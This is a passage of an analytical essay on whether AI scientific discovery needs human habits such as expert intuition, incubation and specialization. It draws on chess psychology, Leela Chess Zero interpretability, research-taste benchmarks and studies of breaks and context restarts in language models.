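Materials science has already tried replacing experiments with simulation on a large scale. In 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind published GNoME, a neural network that predicts which crystals would be stable. It ran in a loop like AlphaEvolve's, in which the network picked promising crystals, a quantum-mechanical calculation checked their energy, and the results became new training data. The share of its picks that passed the energy check rose from under 6% to over 80%.

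GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that looked stable compared with those already known. About 381,000 were still stable when the researchers compared them with one another as well. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. At A-Lab's pace of 58 attempts in 17 days, trying to make all 381,000 would take about 300 years.

Many of the predicted compounds may not be worth making. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of any compound that was novel, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. The calculations also assume that every element has its own fixed place in the crystal, but in many real materials two elements share the same places at random. Josh Leeman and colleagues argued in 2024 that A-Lab had made this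 mistake, and that several of its supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

These criticisms can hold even if most of the calculations are right. GNoME's checker tested whether a crystal would be stable, but chemists also wanted to know whether it was new and what they could use it for. A faster simulation would produce a longer list of crystals without answering either question.

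### Scarce trials and human habits

In fields with fast and reliable checkers, we can learn little from human habits about what AI will need. A mathematician who can try only a few ideas a day has to choose them carefully. AlphaEvolve can test and discard thousands, so although its choices still matter, it can succeed despite making many more bad ones.

In drug development, an AI faces much the same scarcity of trials as people do. If we apply the removal test and lift the limits on human memory and speed, a clinical trial still takes years and is very expensive. Habits that help people learn a lot from few trials are therefore more likely to reflect a requirement of the task here, which makes the inference from human scientists to AI stronger. That inference would weaken if simulations became good enough to replace most trials.

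Even where trials are scarce, a human habit of discovery is stronger evidence that AI needs something with the same function, such as avoiding wasted tests, than that it needs the mechanism people use.

Faster thinking could even make an AI more deliberate than people. In the 104-week project, people did about a week of thinking for each experiment. An AI that thinks 100 times faster could do 100 weeks' worth while it waits for a single result, without delaying the project. Lieder and Griffiths's account, which weighs the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it takes, implies that an AI should think more when thinking becomes faster and mistakes remain just as harmful. How much more it should think depends on how well existing evidence can predict a test's result.

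## Whether expert intuition is needed

A search for a rare molecule needs a lot of guidance, and medicinal chemists get much of it from expert intuition. Psychologists have studied such quick judgements most closely in chess, where results show how expert a player is.

### What chess masters remember

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began studying chess skill by asking players to think aloud while they chose a move. Chase and Simon (1973) report in *Perception in Chess* that de Groot found masters examined about as many possibilities as weaker players, and perhaps fewer, but masters examined good moves while weaker players spent a lot of time on bad ones.

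Considering only the most promising moves saves a chess player a lot of work. A typical middlegame position offers about 35 legal moves, so there are more than 52 million possible sequences of five moves, counting both sides. A player who considers only the three most promising moves at each step has to examine 243. Knowing which three to consider each time provides almost 18 bits of guidance over the five moves.

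De Groot also showed players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters and masters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly. To find out whether masters simply have better memories, Chase and Simon tested a master, a strong club player and a beginner on positions from real games and on boards with the same pieces placed at random. On real positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly after five seconds, the club player eight and the beginner four. On the random boards, the master had no advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner did on real positions.

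Chase and Simon explained this with chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as units. Masters, like everyone else, seem to hold about five items in short-term memory, so a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing four or five pieces per item. The timing fits this explanation. When players copied a board that stayed in view, they placed pieces in quick bursts between glances, rarely pausing more than two seconds within a burst. Their pauses followed a similar pattern when they worked from memory.

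Chase and Simon studied only three players, and later work corrected some details. Gobet and Simon (1996) showed in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* that strong players do recall random positions slightly better than weaker players. This fits the theory quite well, because a player who knows many patterns will recognize a few that arise by chance. Masters' chunks also turned out to be larger than the six or seven pieces Chase and Simon had taken as the maximum.

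By the usual estimate, a chess master stores about 50,000 chunks. Early calculations ranged from 10,000 to 100,000, and later computer models of chess memory used as many as 300,000. Players remember a position less well when it is mirrored, which suggests that they store the same group of pieces on different squares as a different chunk.

Simon concluded in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A familiar cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. In Chase and Simon's account, years of practice replace slow, conscious reasoning with "fast, unconscious perceptual processing". The memory experiments support this only indirectly, because participants didn't have to choose a move. Masters' understanding of chess might explain why they remember positions well, rather than come from the patterns they have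 stored.

### When to trust a hunch

Recognition helps only if the past is a good guide to the present. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree about intuition, but in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had a chance to learn its regularities through practice and good feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

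Chess meets both conditions, but drug discovery meets them only in part. A chemist may learn within weeks whether a molecule binds to its target, and can see thousands of such results in a career. But if a drug takes ten years to develop, a chemist who works on one project at a time for 40 years will find out only four times whether a molecule helps patients.

Feedback is also poor for people who judge which ideas deserve attention, since an editor rarely learns what a rejected project might have led to. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to read short descriptions of management studies and guess which of four tiers of journal had published each one. They were right 36.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. Experts with longer careers,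 more confidence or more knowledge of the topic were no more accurate. However, the descriptions left out the methods and results, so the experts had less information than usual.

Scientists seem to be better than language models at judging when they can predict an experiment's result. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences and judged how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. Their predictions were correct about 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable and about 5% of the time on those they thought required an experiment. The language models in the same test did not reliably indicate which of their predictions to trust.

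Frontier research therefore meets the two conditions better in some areas than in others. A chemist working on a new disease may still have good intuitions about which molecules will dissolve, because that doesn't depend on the disease, but a hunch about what causes the disease may have almost no basis.

### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, doubted that anyone could fully state what a skilled person knows. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Most of us can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others but can't say how. In Polanyi's other well-known example, a cyclist stays upright by steering in curves whose sharpness, for a given angle of lean, varies inversely with the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and reading it doesn't teach anyone to ride. Polanyi thought scientists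 rely on the same kind of knowledge when they sense that a problem is worth pursuing.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued more directly against Simon. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart say that beginners follow rules, while experts respond to a situation as a whole. In their view, stored patterns can't explain this, because a person has to know which features matter before matching a situation to a pattern. They also describe an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

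Kaplan's games suggest that a strong player needs little conscious reasoning to play fast chess. But Simon would have expected that too, because he thought recognition was unconscious. The two sides disagree about whether the skill consists of separate patterns that someone could in principle list.

Neural networks offer a third possibility, in which skill is spread over millions of numbers adjusted by training rather than stored as a list of rules or chunks. This supports Polanyi and Dreyfus's view that skill is hard to put into words, but it counts against the idea that a machine can't have it. Dreyfus thought networks were more promising than rule-based programs, although he doubted that they would generalize as people do.

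### How a network learns from search

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. Its successor AlphaZero started from only the rules, and it learned chess as well as Go. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the same method of training in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program:

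1. The network processes a position once. It gives each legal move a probability and predicts who will win.
2. A search explores what could happen next. It spends most of its time on moves that the network rated highly or that lead to good positions.
3. The program plays the move that the search visited most.
4. Afterwards, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the share of visits each move received, and its prediction comes closer to the actual result.

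Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search spends 60% of its visits on that move. Training then raises the network's probability toward 60%. The next search starts from better guesses and can find still better moves, which become new training data. The network thus learns to find in one pass moves that previously required a slow search, and Chase and Simon thought practice does much the same for people.

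Search still adds a great deal to playing strength. In 2017, Google DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, with and without its search. The network alone had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, of 3,055, close to that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion two years earlier. With search, the rating was 5,185. Under the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

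In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess without searching during play. They had Stockfish, a leading chess program, evaluate the moves in each position from 10 million games, which gave them about 15 billion examples. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these evaluations and played the move with the best prediction. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Later that year, Monroe and Chalmers matched that standard with a network that needed about a thirtieth of the computation.

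Both networks learned from the results of search, so they don't show that a discoverer can do without search altogether. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish's evaluations, and Monroe and Chalmers' learned from games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. Ruoss and colleagues also found that their network could fail to finish a game it was winning easily. When it rated several moves as almost certain to win, it might switch between plans without completing any, so the researchers used Stockfish to choose the move in those cases.

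### Can a hunch contain a plan?

A network that answers in one pass may still be looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network with its search turned off. They chose puzzles with one winning line of play and ran three tests:

- They altered the board slightly, then copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered position into the original. This disrupted the correct answer most when the square was one where a later move in the winning line would land.
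- They cut a connection that carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Cutting that one connection often made the correct move much less likely.
- They trained a simple model to read the third move from the network's internal activity. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated this, the model was right in up to 90% of the puzzles that Leela solves.

Nobody had programmed the network to represent future moves. Jenner and colleagues noted that they had studied only one line of play at a time and hadn't tested whether the network compares several. They also warned that chess may favor looking ahead unusually strongly. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs that the network does consider alternative lines and can represent moves up to seven ahead, though the extent varies greatly between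 positions.

Comparing lines of play by where they lead is close to consequentialist planning, so the finding weakens the argument that because people discover so much by hunches, AI science won't need a planner. A hunch can be quick and unexplained and still come from a process that predicts what will happen. But this doesn't show that every hunch involves planning. When a network predicts whether a molecule will dissolve, for example, there is no sequence of moves to evaluate.

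Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee that a network will act on what it finds. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move Leela's network would choose if processing stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move but the network's final move was different. The look-ahead was working normally in these cases. Most of the winning moves were part of a sacrifice, and the later layers replaced them with safer moves. When the researchers reduced the weight the network gave to avoiding threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

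### Tests of research taste

AI researchers call a scientist's sense of what to pursue "research taste". *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, or choosing which problem to work on, and tactical taste, or choosing how to approach it. Early AI research agents had little of either. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts in 2025 to have agents carry out a research project, three of which failed. In one case, the agents' starting system performed 95% below the established standard, which made any comparison meaningless. The agents went on testing their hypothesis anyway, where an experienced researcher would probably have stopped at once.

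Later tests differ mainly in what they count as a right answer. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) uses measured results, testing whether a model can predict which of two ideas performed better in published experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) let a model design a series of experiments, which a second AI carries out. They compare the first model's progress with that of the best human expert who tried the same task with the same computing budget.

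Other tests rely on human opinion. Gong and colleagues had models guess journal tiers, as the editors did. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and measured how closely their proposals matched the papers people published in 2026. The AI figures below are the best results, except for the last, which is an average.

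| Test | Right answer | People | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* | Measured result, from two options | 48.9% | 64.4% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Progress per hour of computing | 1 | 2.3 |
| Gong and colleagues | Journal tier, from four options | 41.6% | 59.2% |
| Baig and colleagues | Researchers' preference, from two options | 77% | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Match with ideas in 2026 papers | 100% | 18% |

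AI did better than people in both tests that used measured results. The system that compared pairs of ideas had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, but it was also right 63.6% of the time about unpublished ideas, so it can't have relied only on memorized results. Jaffe and Sherburn's figure, which is for Claude Opus 5.5, is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). They also chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, so their result applies to choosing experiments when trials take fairly few resources, and doesn't cover choosing the problem.

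The human lead in Baig and colleagues' test is harder to interpret. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The 77% applies to 92 pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because a researcher felt strongly about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart out of five. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that both the researchers and the models could have done better with more time.

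Matching what people publish next isn't quite the same as good taste, either. In Zhong and colleagues' test, Llama 4 Scout, an older model, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. On average, the reviewers rated AI proposals 20 points out of 100 below human papers for expected success, but only four points below for presentation. Proposals that resembled no human paper had the lowest expected success, which suggests they weren't good ideas people had overlooked. The reviewers weren't supposed to know which documents came from AI, but they correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals, which may have affected their scores. Most of the six models were also small or inexpensive.

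Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which researchers found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had made a mistake, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the person's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had made a mistake, the results show that the models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

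Some of these skills may have little to do with intuition. Jaffe and Sherburn let models write at any length before choosing an experiment, so a model could have reached a good choice by reasoning. In Baig and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 was right 48% of the time when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. But Gong and colleagues found the opposite for journal tiers, where models that learned directly from thousands of examples were right 55% to 59% of the time and one trained to reason step by step was right 40% of the time. Leading models given written criteria from experts averaged 31%.

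Gong and colleagues' result is close to what Polanyi would have predicted. Models picked up little of a field's taste from written criteria and much more from examples. But this taste includes fashion as well as quality, because the models learned what good journals accept. A version trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 was right only 47% of the time about papers from 2025, and it rated them too highly because journals had become harder to get into.

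### What the task requires

A discoverer needs some fast judgement, and we can show this without evidence about people. Suppose a discoverer could judge a molecule only by reasoning about it. Each step of the reasoning would involve many things to consider, and choosing among them would take more reasoning. At some point the discoverer has to choose without deliberating, as AlphaZero's search does when it relies on the network to suggest moves. That choice can follow a crude rule, like BACON's. The discoverer has to learn from cases how to choose only when nobody can write down a good enough rule.

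A computer can store every piece on a chessboard separately, so it doesn't need the chunks that people use to fit a position into five items of memory. But it still can't examine every possible game, and AlphaZero relied on learned guidance even though it had far more computing power for calculating moves than a brain has.

The evidence from convergence is mixed. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it can't have copied its judgement from people. But people designed it to combine quick judgements with a slower search, so it's unsurprising that it works that way. The look-ahead in Leela's network is stronger evidence, because it emerged in training without anyone designing it.

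Whether search can replace expert intuition depends on the resources each trial takes. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used rules written by people and examined about 200 million positions per second. A lot of search and some written rules can therefore replace a master's intuition in chess. AlphaZero later beat a contemporary version of Stockfish, another chess program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish did. A drug company can test far fewer molecules in patients than a chess program can examine positions, so it has much more use for good guesses.

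The task therefore seems to require learned guidance wherever trials are scarce and nobody can write adequate rules, but it doesn't require that guidance to be tacit. People can't explain their hunches partly because they have no access to the processes that produce them, which is a human limit. Networks are hard to explain because they contain so many small regularities. Reading a printed list of a chess master's 50,000 chunks at one per minute would take 833 hours, and the reader would still not play like a master.

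A network's judgement may nevertheless be easier to examine than a person's. Researchers can stop Leela's network partway through its computation, see which move it ranks highest at that point, and make it less likely to choose safe moves. Kutchukian and colleagues had to infer what their 19 chemists were looking for from the molecules the chemists picked.

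## Whether incubation, setting a problem aside, is needed

Chess masters have their hunches while looking at the board, but scientists also describe ideas that arrived after they had stopped working. The best-known account comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. Around 1880 he spent two weeks trying to prove that a certain family of functions, which he later named Fuchsian, could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and found some. Soon afterwards he went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics until, as he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry, "without anything in my former thoughts seeming to have paved the way". He carried on with a conversation and checked the idea when he got home.

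Poincaré had similar experiences on a clifftop walk and during army service, and called such moments "a manifest sign of long, unconscious prior work". Another French mathematician, Jacques Hadamard, agreed in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). Hadamard argued that discovery means combining ideas, that nearly all combinations are useless, and that we become aware only of the few promising ones. He concluded that the unconscious mind must both build the combinations and choose among them, guided by a sense of mathematical beauty.

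### What a memoir can prove

Such accounts are reasonable evidence that an idea can seem to come from nowhere, though even this evidence depends on memory. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, points out that Poincaré was describing events from nearly 30 years earlier, although he was still doing mathematics and could have used recent examples. Some other famous accounts have turned out to be false, including Mozart's account of whole compositions arriving in his head. Hadamard quotes at length a letter describing this.

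Even an accurate memoir can't show what happened between working on a problem and having the idea that solved it, because the author didn't observe it. *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects* (Kaplan and Davidson, 1989) quotes a chemist, J. E. Teeple, who had a "revelation" while reading a detective story on a train. He happened to know roughly what time it was, and worked out that he had been staring at the same page for almost three quarters of an hour. He had been thinking hard about the problem and had forgotten doing so.

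Memoirs leave out the breaks that led nowhere, and nobody knows whether Poincaré would have had the idea that came to him as he boarded a bus sooner if he had stayed at his desk. Hadamard complained that a survey of mathematicians had asked about their successes and not their failures. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995), Herbert Simon, who explained intuition as recognition, lists the bus story among those that surround discovery with mysticism, and argues that normal thought processes can explain it.

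### What a break might do

Psychologists have proposed several explanations of why a break might help, and they predict different things:

- Unconscious search: the mind goes on combining ideas. A break should then help even if it comes before any conscious work, and should help less if the person spends it on something that needs the same mental resources.
- Forgetting: the person loses their grip on a wrong approach. In the version that Simon published in 1966, people forget the details of their failed attempts but keep some useful facts they learned along the way. A break should help most when something has misled them, and do nothing for people who haven't started.
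- Chance cues: the person comes across something relevant, as Archimedes supposedly did when his bath water rose. The benefit should depend on what happens during the break.
- Rest: the person recovers from fatigue. Doing nothing should work at least as well as doing another task.

Hadamard accepted that rest or forgetting could explain a discovery made by returning to a problem months later. He rejected both explanations for the idea Poincaré had while stepping onto an omnibus, because rest and forgetting only prepare the mind for new work, and Poincaré had no time for any.

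That argument assumes a sudden idea must have taken a long time to prepare. In *Generative insight*, Smith, Chandolia and colleagues (2025) asked 52 students to list things such as four-footed animals or uses for a brick, and to press a button when an idea surprised them. Surprising ideas followed pauses of 15.5 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. The researchers suggest that people run out of one kind of answer, such as farm animals, and switch to another, such as dinosaurs. If so, an idea can seem to come from nowhere after a few seconds of being stuck. However, the pauses don't show what the students' minds were doing.

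### What the experiments found

In a typical experiment, one group works on a puzzle without stopping, and another works for the same total time but takes a break partway through. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 such studies. Gilhooly reports that the average benefit was 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took a break did better than about 61% of those who didn't.

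Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand, and less when they did a demanding task during the break. Breaks also helped more with open-ended tasks, such as thinking of uses for a brick, than with puzzles that have one answer. For word puzzles, an easy task during the break worked better than rest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if breaks helped by letting people rest.

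*Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a newer analysis of 195 effect sizes from 52 studies, found a somewhat larger average benefit of 0.393 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.253 to 0.533). The effect depended on what kind of cues people had seen, and Liu and colleagues interpreted the results for misleading cues as a sign that breaks loosen rigid thinking. The benefit did not clearly depend on how demanding the break was. This favors forgetting over unconscious search, but it conflicts with what Sio and Ormerod found.

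Experiments support both forgetting and unconscious work as explanations. In one that Gilhooly describes, people who had seen misleading cues were more likely to solve word problems once they had forgotten the cues, and longer breaks led to more forgetting. But Gilhooly's team found that a break right after the instructions, before people could have fixed on a wrong approach, also helped them think of unusual uses for objects, and helped more than a later break. Forgetting can't explain that, and Gilhooly thinks unconscious work is the best remaining candidate.

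Even if Gilhooly is right that people work on a problem unconsciously while it is set aside, that work is probably quite simple. Gilhooly argues that nobody could multiply 364 by 279 unconsciously, because the intermediate results have to stay in working memory. Poincaré said much the same about long calculations. That leaves activity spreading loosely from one idea to related ones, which could suggest a connection but couldn't carry out a proof.

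These experiments are very unlike research. Most of the 17 that Kaplan and Davidson reviewed took less than an hour. In one of the more demanding ones, Silveira (1971) asked people to join four three-link chains into a necklace at a total cost of 15 cents, when opening a link cost 2 cents and closing one cost 3. The solution is to take one chain apart completely and use its links to join the others. Only those who worked for 13 minutes and then took three and a half hours off did better than people who worked without a break. Silveira replicated this result, but Robert Olton couldn't.

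In most of the studies where a break helped by itself, the break lasted six to 16 times as long as the work before it. There is no reason to think this ratio holds for much longer periods of work, such as a fortnight on Fuchsian functions, where it would mean a break of 12 to 32 weeks. The same problem arises in applying any of these figures to mathematicians.

### Physicists and writers at work

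In *When the Muses Strike*, Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019) asked 72 physicists and 113 professional writers to describe, each night for one or two weeks, their most important creative idea of the day and what they had been doing when it came. An idea counted as a product of mind wandering only if the person was doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something else. In two separate studies, 19% to 20% of the ideas met that definition.

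The share was probably lower for the physicists. In the second study, only 12% of their ideas came while they were doing something unrelated to work, so at most 12% could have come from mind wandering.

Ideas were more likely to come during mind wandering when people had been stuck on a problem. In the first study, 26% of ideas about such problems came during mind wandering, compared with 14% when people had been making steady progress. In the second study, the figures were 20% and 9%. People rated the ideas that came during mind wandering as no more or less creative and important than their other ideas, both at the time and several months later.

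The diaries can't show that mind wandering caused the ideas. They also don't show that it is an efficient way to get them, because people spend a lot of time not working. If someone spent half their waking hours working and half letting their mind wander, they would have a quarter as many of these ideas per hour of wandering as per hour of work. Even when people were stuck, at least 74% of their ideas came while they were working or thinking about the problem. Setting a problem aside seems to help people, but they often get ideas without it.

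### Starting again with a fresh context

Rest has no direct counterpart in a language model, which doesn't get tired and computes nothing between requests. Sending it the same text a month later can produce the same range of answers. The nearest thing to fatigue is a crowded context. In an experiment in *Reasoning Shift* (2026), extra text made models check their own work less. Telling them to check everything again helped, and it helped more when the researchers also removed the extra text.

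For a model, the counterpart of forgetting is deleting the failed attempt and starting again, and models often need this. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems along with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check those solutions first. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, fell from 52% to 18% after seeing one wrong solution, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. On a number puzzle, the new answers resembled the wrong ones in structure. Labeling the wrong solution as wrong did not eliminate the drop in accuracy, much as people can know that an approach has failed and still be unable to think of another.

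The longer a model has followed a wrong approach, the harder it is for the model to recover. *ParaThinker* (2025) reports that a small model became less accurate as the flawed openings it was given to continue were lengthened from 100 to 1,600 tokens. In an example from *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model wrongly assumed that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle, and later produced arguments for this mistake. It found the right answer after the researchers deleted the assumption and everything after it, then let the model continue from there.

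Suppose a model picks a wrong approach 80% of the time and never recovers from it. A single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, however long it runs. Ten independent attempts include at least one success 89% of the time, and a checker can find it. Cheng and colleagues found a similar contrast in GPT-OSS-20B, whose accuracy fell as it repeatedly revised its own answers but rose when it took a majority vote among independent ones. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that discarding attempts early, when their first steps looked unpromising, cut computation by up to 70% without reducing accuracy.

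Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, calls it a category error to compare a fresh session with incubation, because a model has no unconscious and no experience of time passing. That is right if incubation works through rest or unconscious work, but if it works through forgetting, a fresh session does the same job without the wait. In Song's experiment, Claude looked for 150 errors planted in 30 documents and programs. On a scale that combines errors found with false alarms, a review in a fresh session scored 28.6 and a second review in the original session scored 21.7. A single review in the original session scored 27.1, which wasn't significantly worse than the fresh session. None of the conditions included a delay, so the experiment didn't test whether waiting helps.

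A full restart can also delete too much. In Simon's account, people forget their failed approach but keep what they learned, whereas a full restart loses both. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut off a small model's failed attempts at ten points and let the model continue from each. In the examples shown, the model often recovered from the early cuts, but beyond a certain point its chances dropped sharply. The best place to restart is therefore just before that point, where the useful early steps are kept. Finding that point is fairly easy when an attempt takes minutes and someone can run it 16 times from each cut. After a year of research, an AI would instead have to decide which of its notes contain knowledge and which contain the mistake.

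### Cues and hidden search

An AI can search the literature for a cue or ask for a hint instead of waiting to come across one by chance. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) tested how much a hint helps and whether its timing matters. It gave models a sketch of the argument for proofs they had failed to complete, either at the start or after they had worked alone for a while. GPT-5.4 solved 8 of 45 cases without the sketch, 30 with an early one and 29 with a late one, so it had almost nothing to gain from discarding its earlier work. Muse Spark 1.2 solved 1 of 71 without the sketch, 34 with an early one and only 17 with a late one. Its earlier work apparently got in the way, so it might have done better by starting again with the sketch.

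If incubation is unconscious search, a machine can do the same search explicitly. A mathematician with 1,000 relevant ideas could pair them in 499,500 ways. An AI that spent one second on each pair would need almost six days, and 1,000 copies dividing the work would need about eight minutes. Developers could also have an AI recombine its memories between tasks, searching notes from old projects for connections to unsolved problems. This would come closest to what Poincaré thought his mind was doing on the excursion.

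The harder part is choosing among the combinations, as Hadamard recognized when he concluded that "invention is choice". Poincaré credited the mathematician's sense of beauty with making that choice. Gilhooly suggests a simpler explanation, that the unsolved problem stays active as an unconscious goal and an idea becomes conscious when it connects with that goal. In a machine, a stored statement of the problem and a checker could do the same job. If checking takes little compute, more search can replace whatever the unconscious contributes. Otherwise, the AI needs good judgement about which combinations to test, but it doesn't need to stop working to use that judgement.

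### Human limit or task requirement

Having to wait to forget is fairly clearly a human limit under the removal test. People can't delete a memory at will, so they have to wait for it to fade, while a developer can clear a model's context at once. But models get stuck too, and any searcher that builds on its earlier steps risks building on a wrong one. The task requires some way to abandon a failing approach, and restarts are an easy substitute for incubation as long as the AI can tell what to keep.

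Another reason to set a problem aside, unrelated to the solver's state of mind, is that information needed to solve it may not exist yet. Andrew Wiles put Fermat's Last Theorem aside when he became a research student in the 1970s, and returned to it in 1986, after Ken Ribet proved that it would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. A sufficiently capable AI might have proved Ribet's result itself instead of waiting. But if an AI needs the result of a clinical trial, it can't get that by restarting or searching longer, and would do better to work on something else until the trial ends.

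## Whether specialization is needed when one system can read everything

Andrew Wiles had already worked on elliptic curves for about a decade when Ribet's result gave him a way to attack Fermat's Last Theorem. A mathematician from another field would have needed years of study before starting. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. As people discover more, each newcomer has to learn more before adding anything. If the burden comes only from short lives and slow learning, a machine that can read everything may not need to specialize.

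### How the burden grows

In Jones's model, how much a person has to learn depends on how deep a field is and how much of it they want to cover. As discoveries make a field deeper, the next generation can train longer, or cover less and work with people who know the rest.

Suppose a discovery requires knowledge of four topics, and each scientist has 40 years for study and research combined. At first a topic takes three years to learn, so one person can learn all four in 12 years and still have 28 left. As the topics get deeper, the choices change:

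| Years to learn one topic | Research years left after learning all four | Topics learned in 12 years | Team needed to cover all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 28 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | none | 1 | 4 |

People who stop training after 12 years keep their 28 years of research, but they have to spend some of it explaining things to one another. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) describes the same problem: as knowledge grows, it is spread over more people, which makes them harder to coordinate. If each colleague takes up 10% of a person's research time, each member of a four-person team has the equivalent of 19.6 years left, which is less than the first generation had but much better than none.

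*As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?* (Jones 2010) reports that journals published 941,000 articles in 2006 and that the annual total doubles about every 13 years. Someone who read an article a day for 40 years would finish 14,600, or 1.6% of the 2006 total.

### What the records show

Jones looked for these effects in patents and Nobel Prizes. Between 1985 and 1999, the age at which US inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Teams grew by 15% to 20% per decade, in papers as well as patents. Inventors working alone became less likely to change fields between patents, while teams changed fields as often as before. We would expect this if teams make up for their members' narrower knowledge.

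The age at which Nobel Prize winners did their prizewinning work rose by 5.8 years over the 20th century, though Jones attributes about half of that increase to the aging of scientists as a group. The two world wars provide a better test of whether training matters. When a war interrupted scientists' education, they finished it later and made their great discoveries later too, so they apparently couldn't skip the training they had missed.

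The collapse of the Soviet Union provided another test of Jones's model, which Clancy, in *What's New Under the Sun*, describes as close to an experiment. Soviet mathematicians had been especially strong in some subfields, and their work suddenly became much easier to obtain in the West. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis found that mathematicians in those subfields then formed larger teams and specialized more, compared with mathematicians in other subfields.

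Studies of scientists' publications are less consistent. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues (2023) counted scientists as generalists if no single field accounted for half of their papers. The share of generalists fell from about 55% in the 1960s to 40% in the 2010s. But in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) found that teams grew by 37% between 2010 and 2022 while the breadth of established scientists hardly changed. Scientists may have done most of their narrowing by 2010, but then something else must explain why teams kept growing.

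The two studies also differ on which kind of scientist does better. Risha and colleagues compared interdisciplinary teams and found that teams of generalists had 31% higher odds of producing a highly disruptive paper, meaning one that later work cites without also citing its sources. Nee and colleagues found that papers got more citations when a contributor had more experience in the paper's subfield, while breadth made little difference. Both could be right, because a paper can be cited often without being disruptive. The pace of a field may matter too. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites an argument that specialists do better where new knowledge arrives quickly and generalists where it arrives slowly.

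### Why discoveries take more effort

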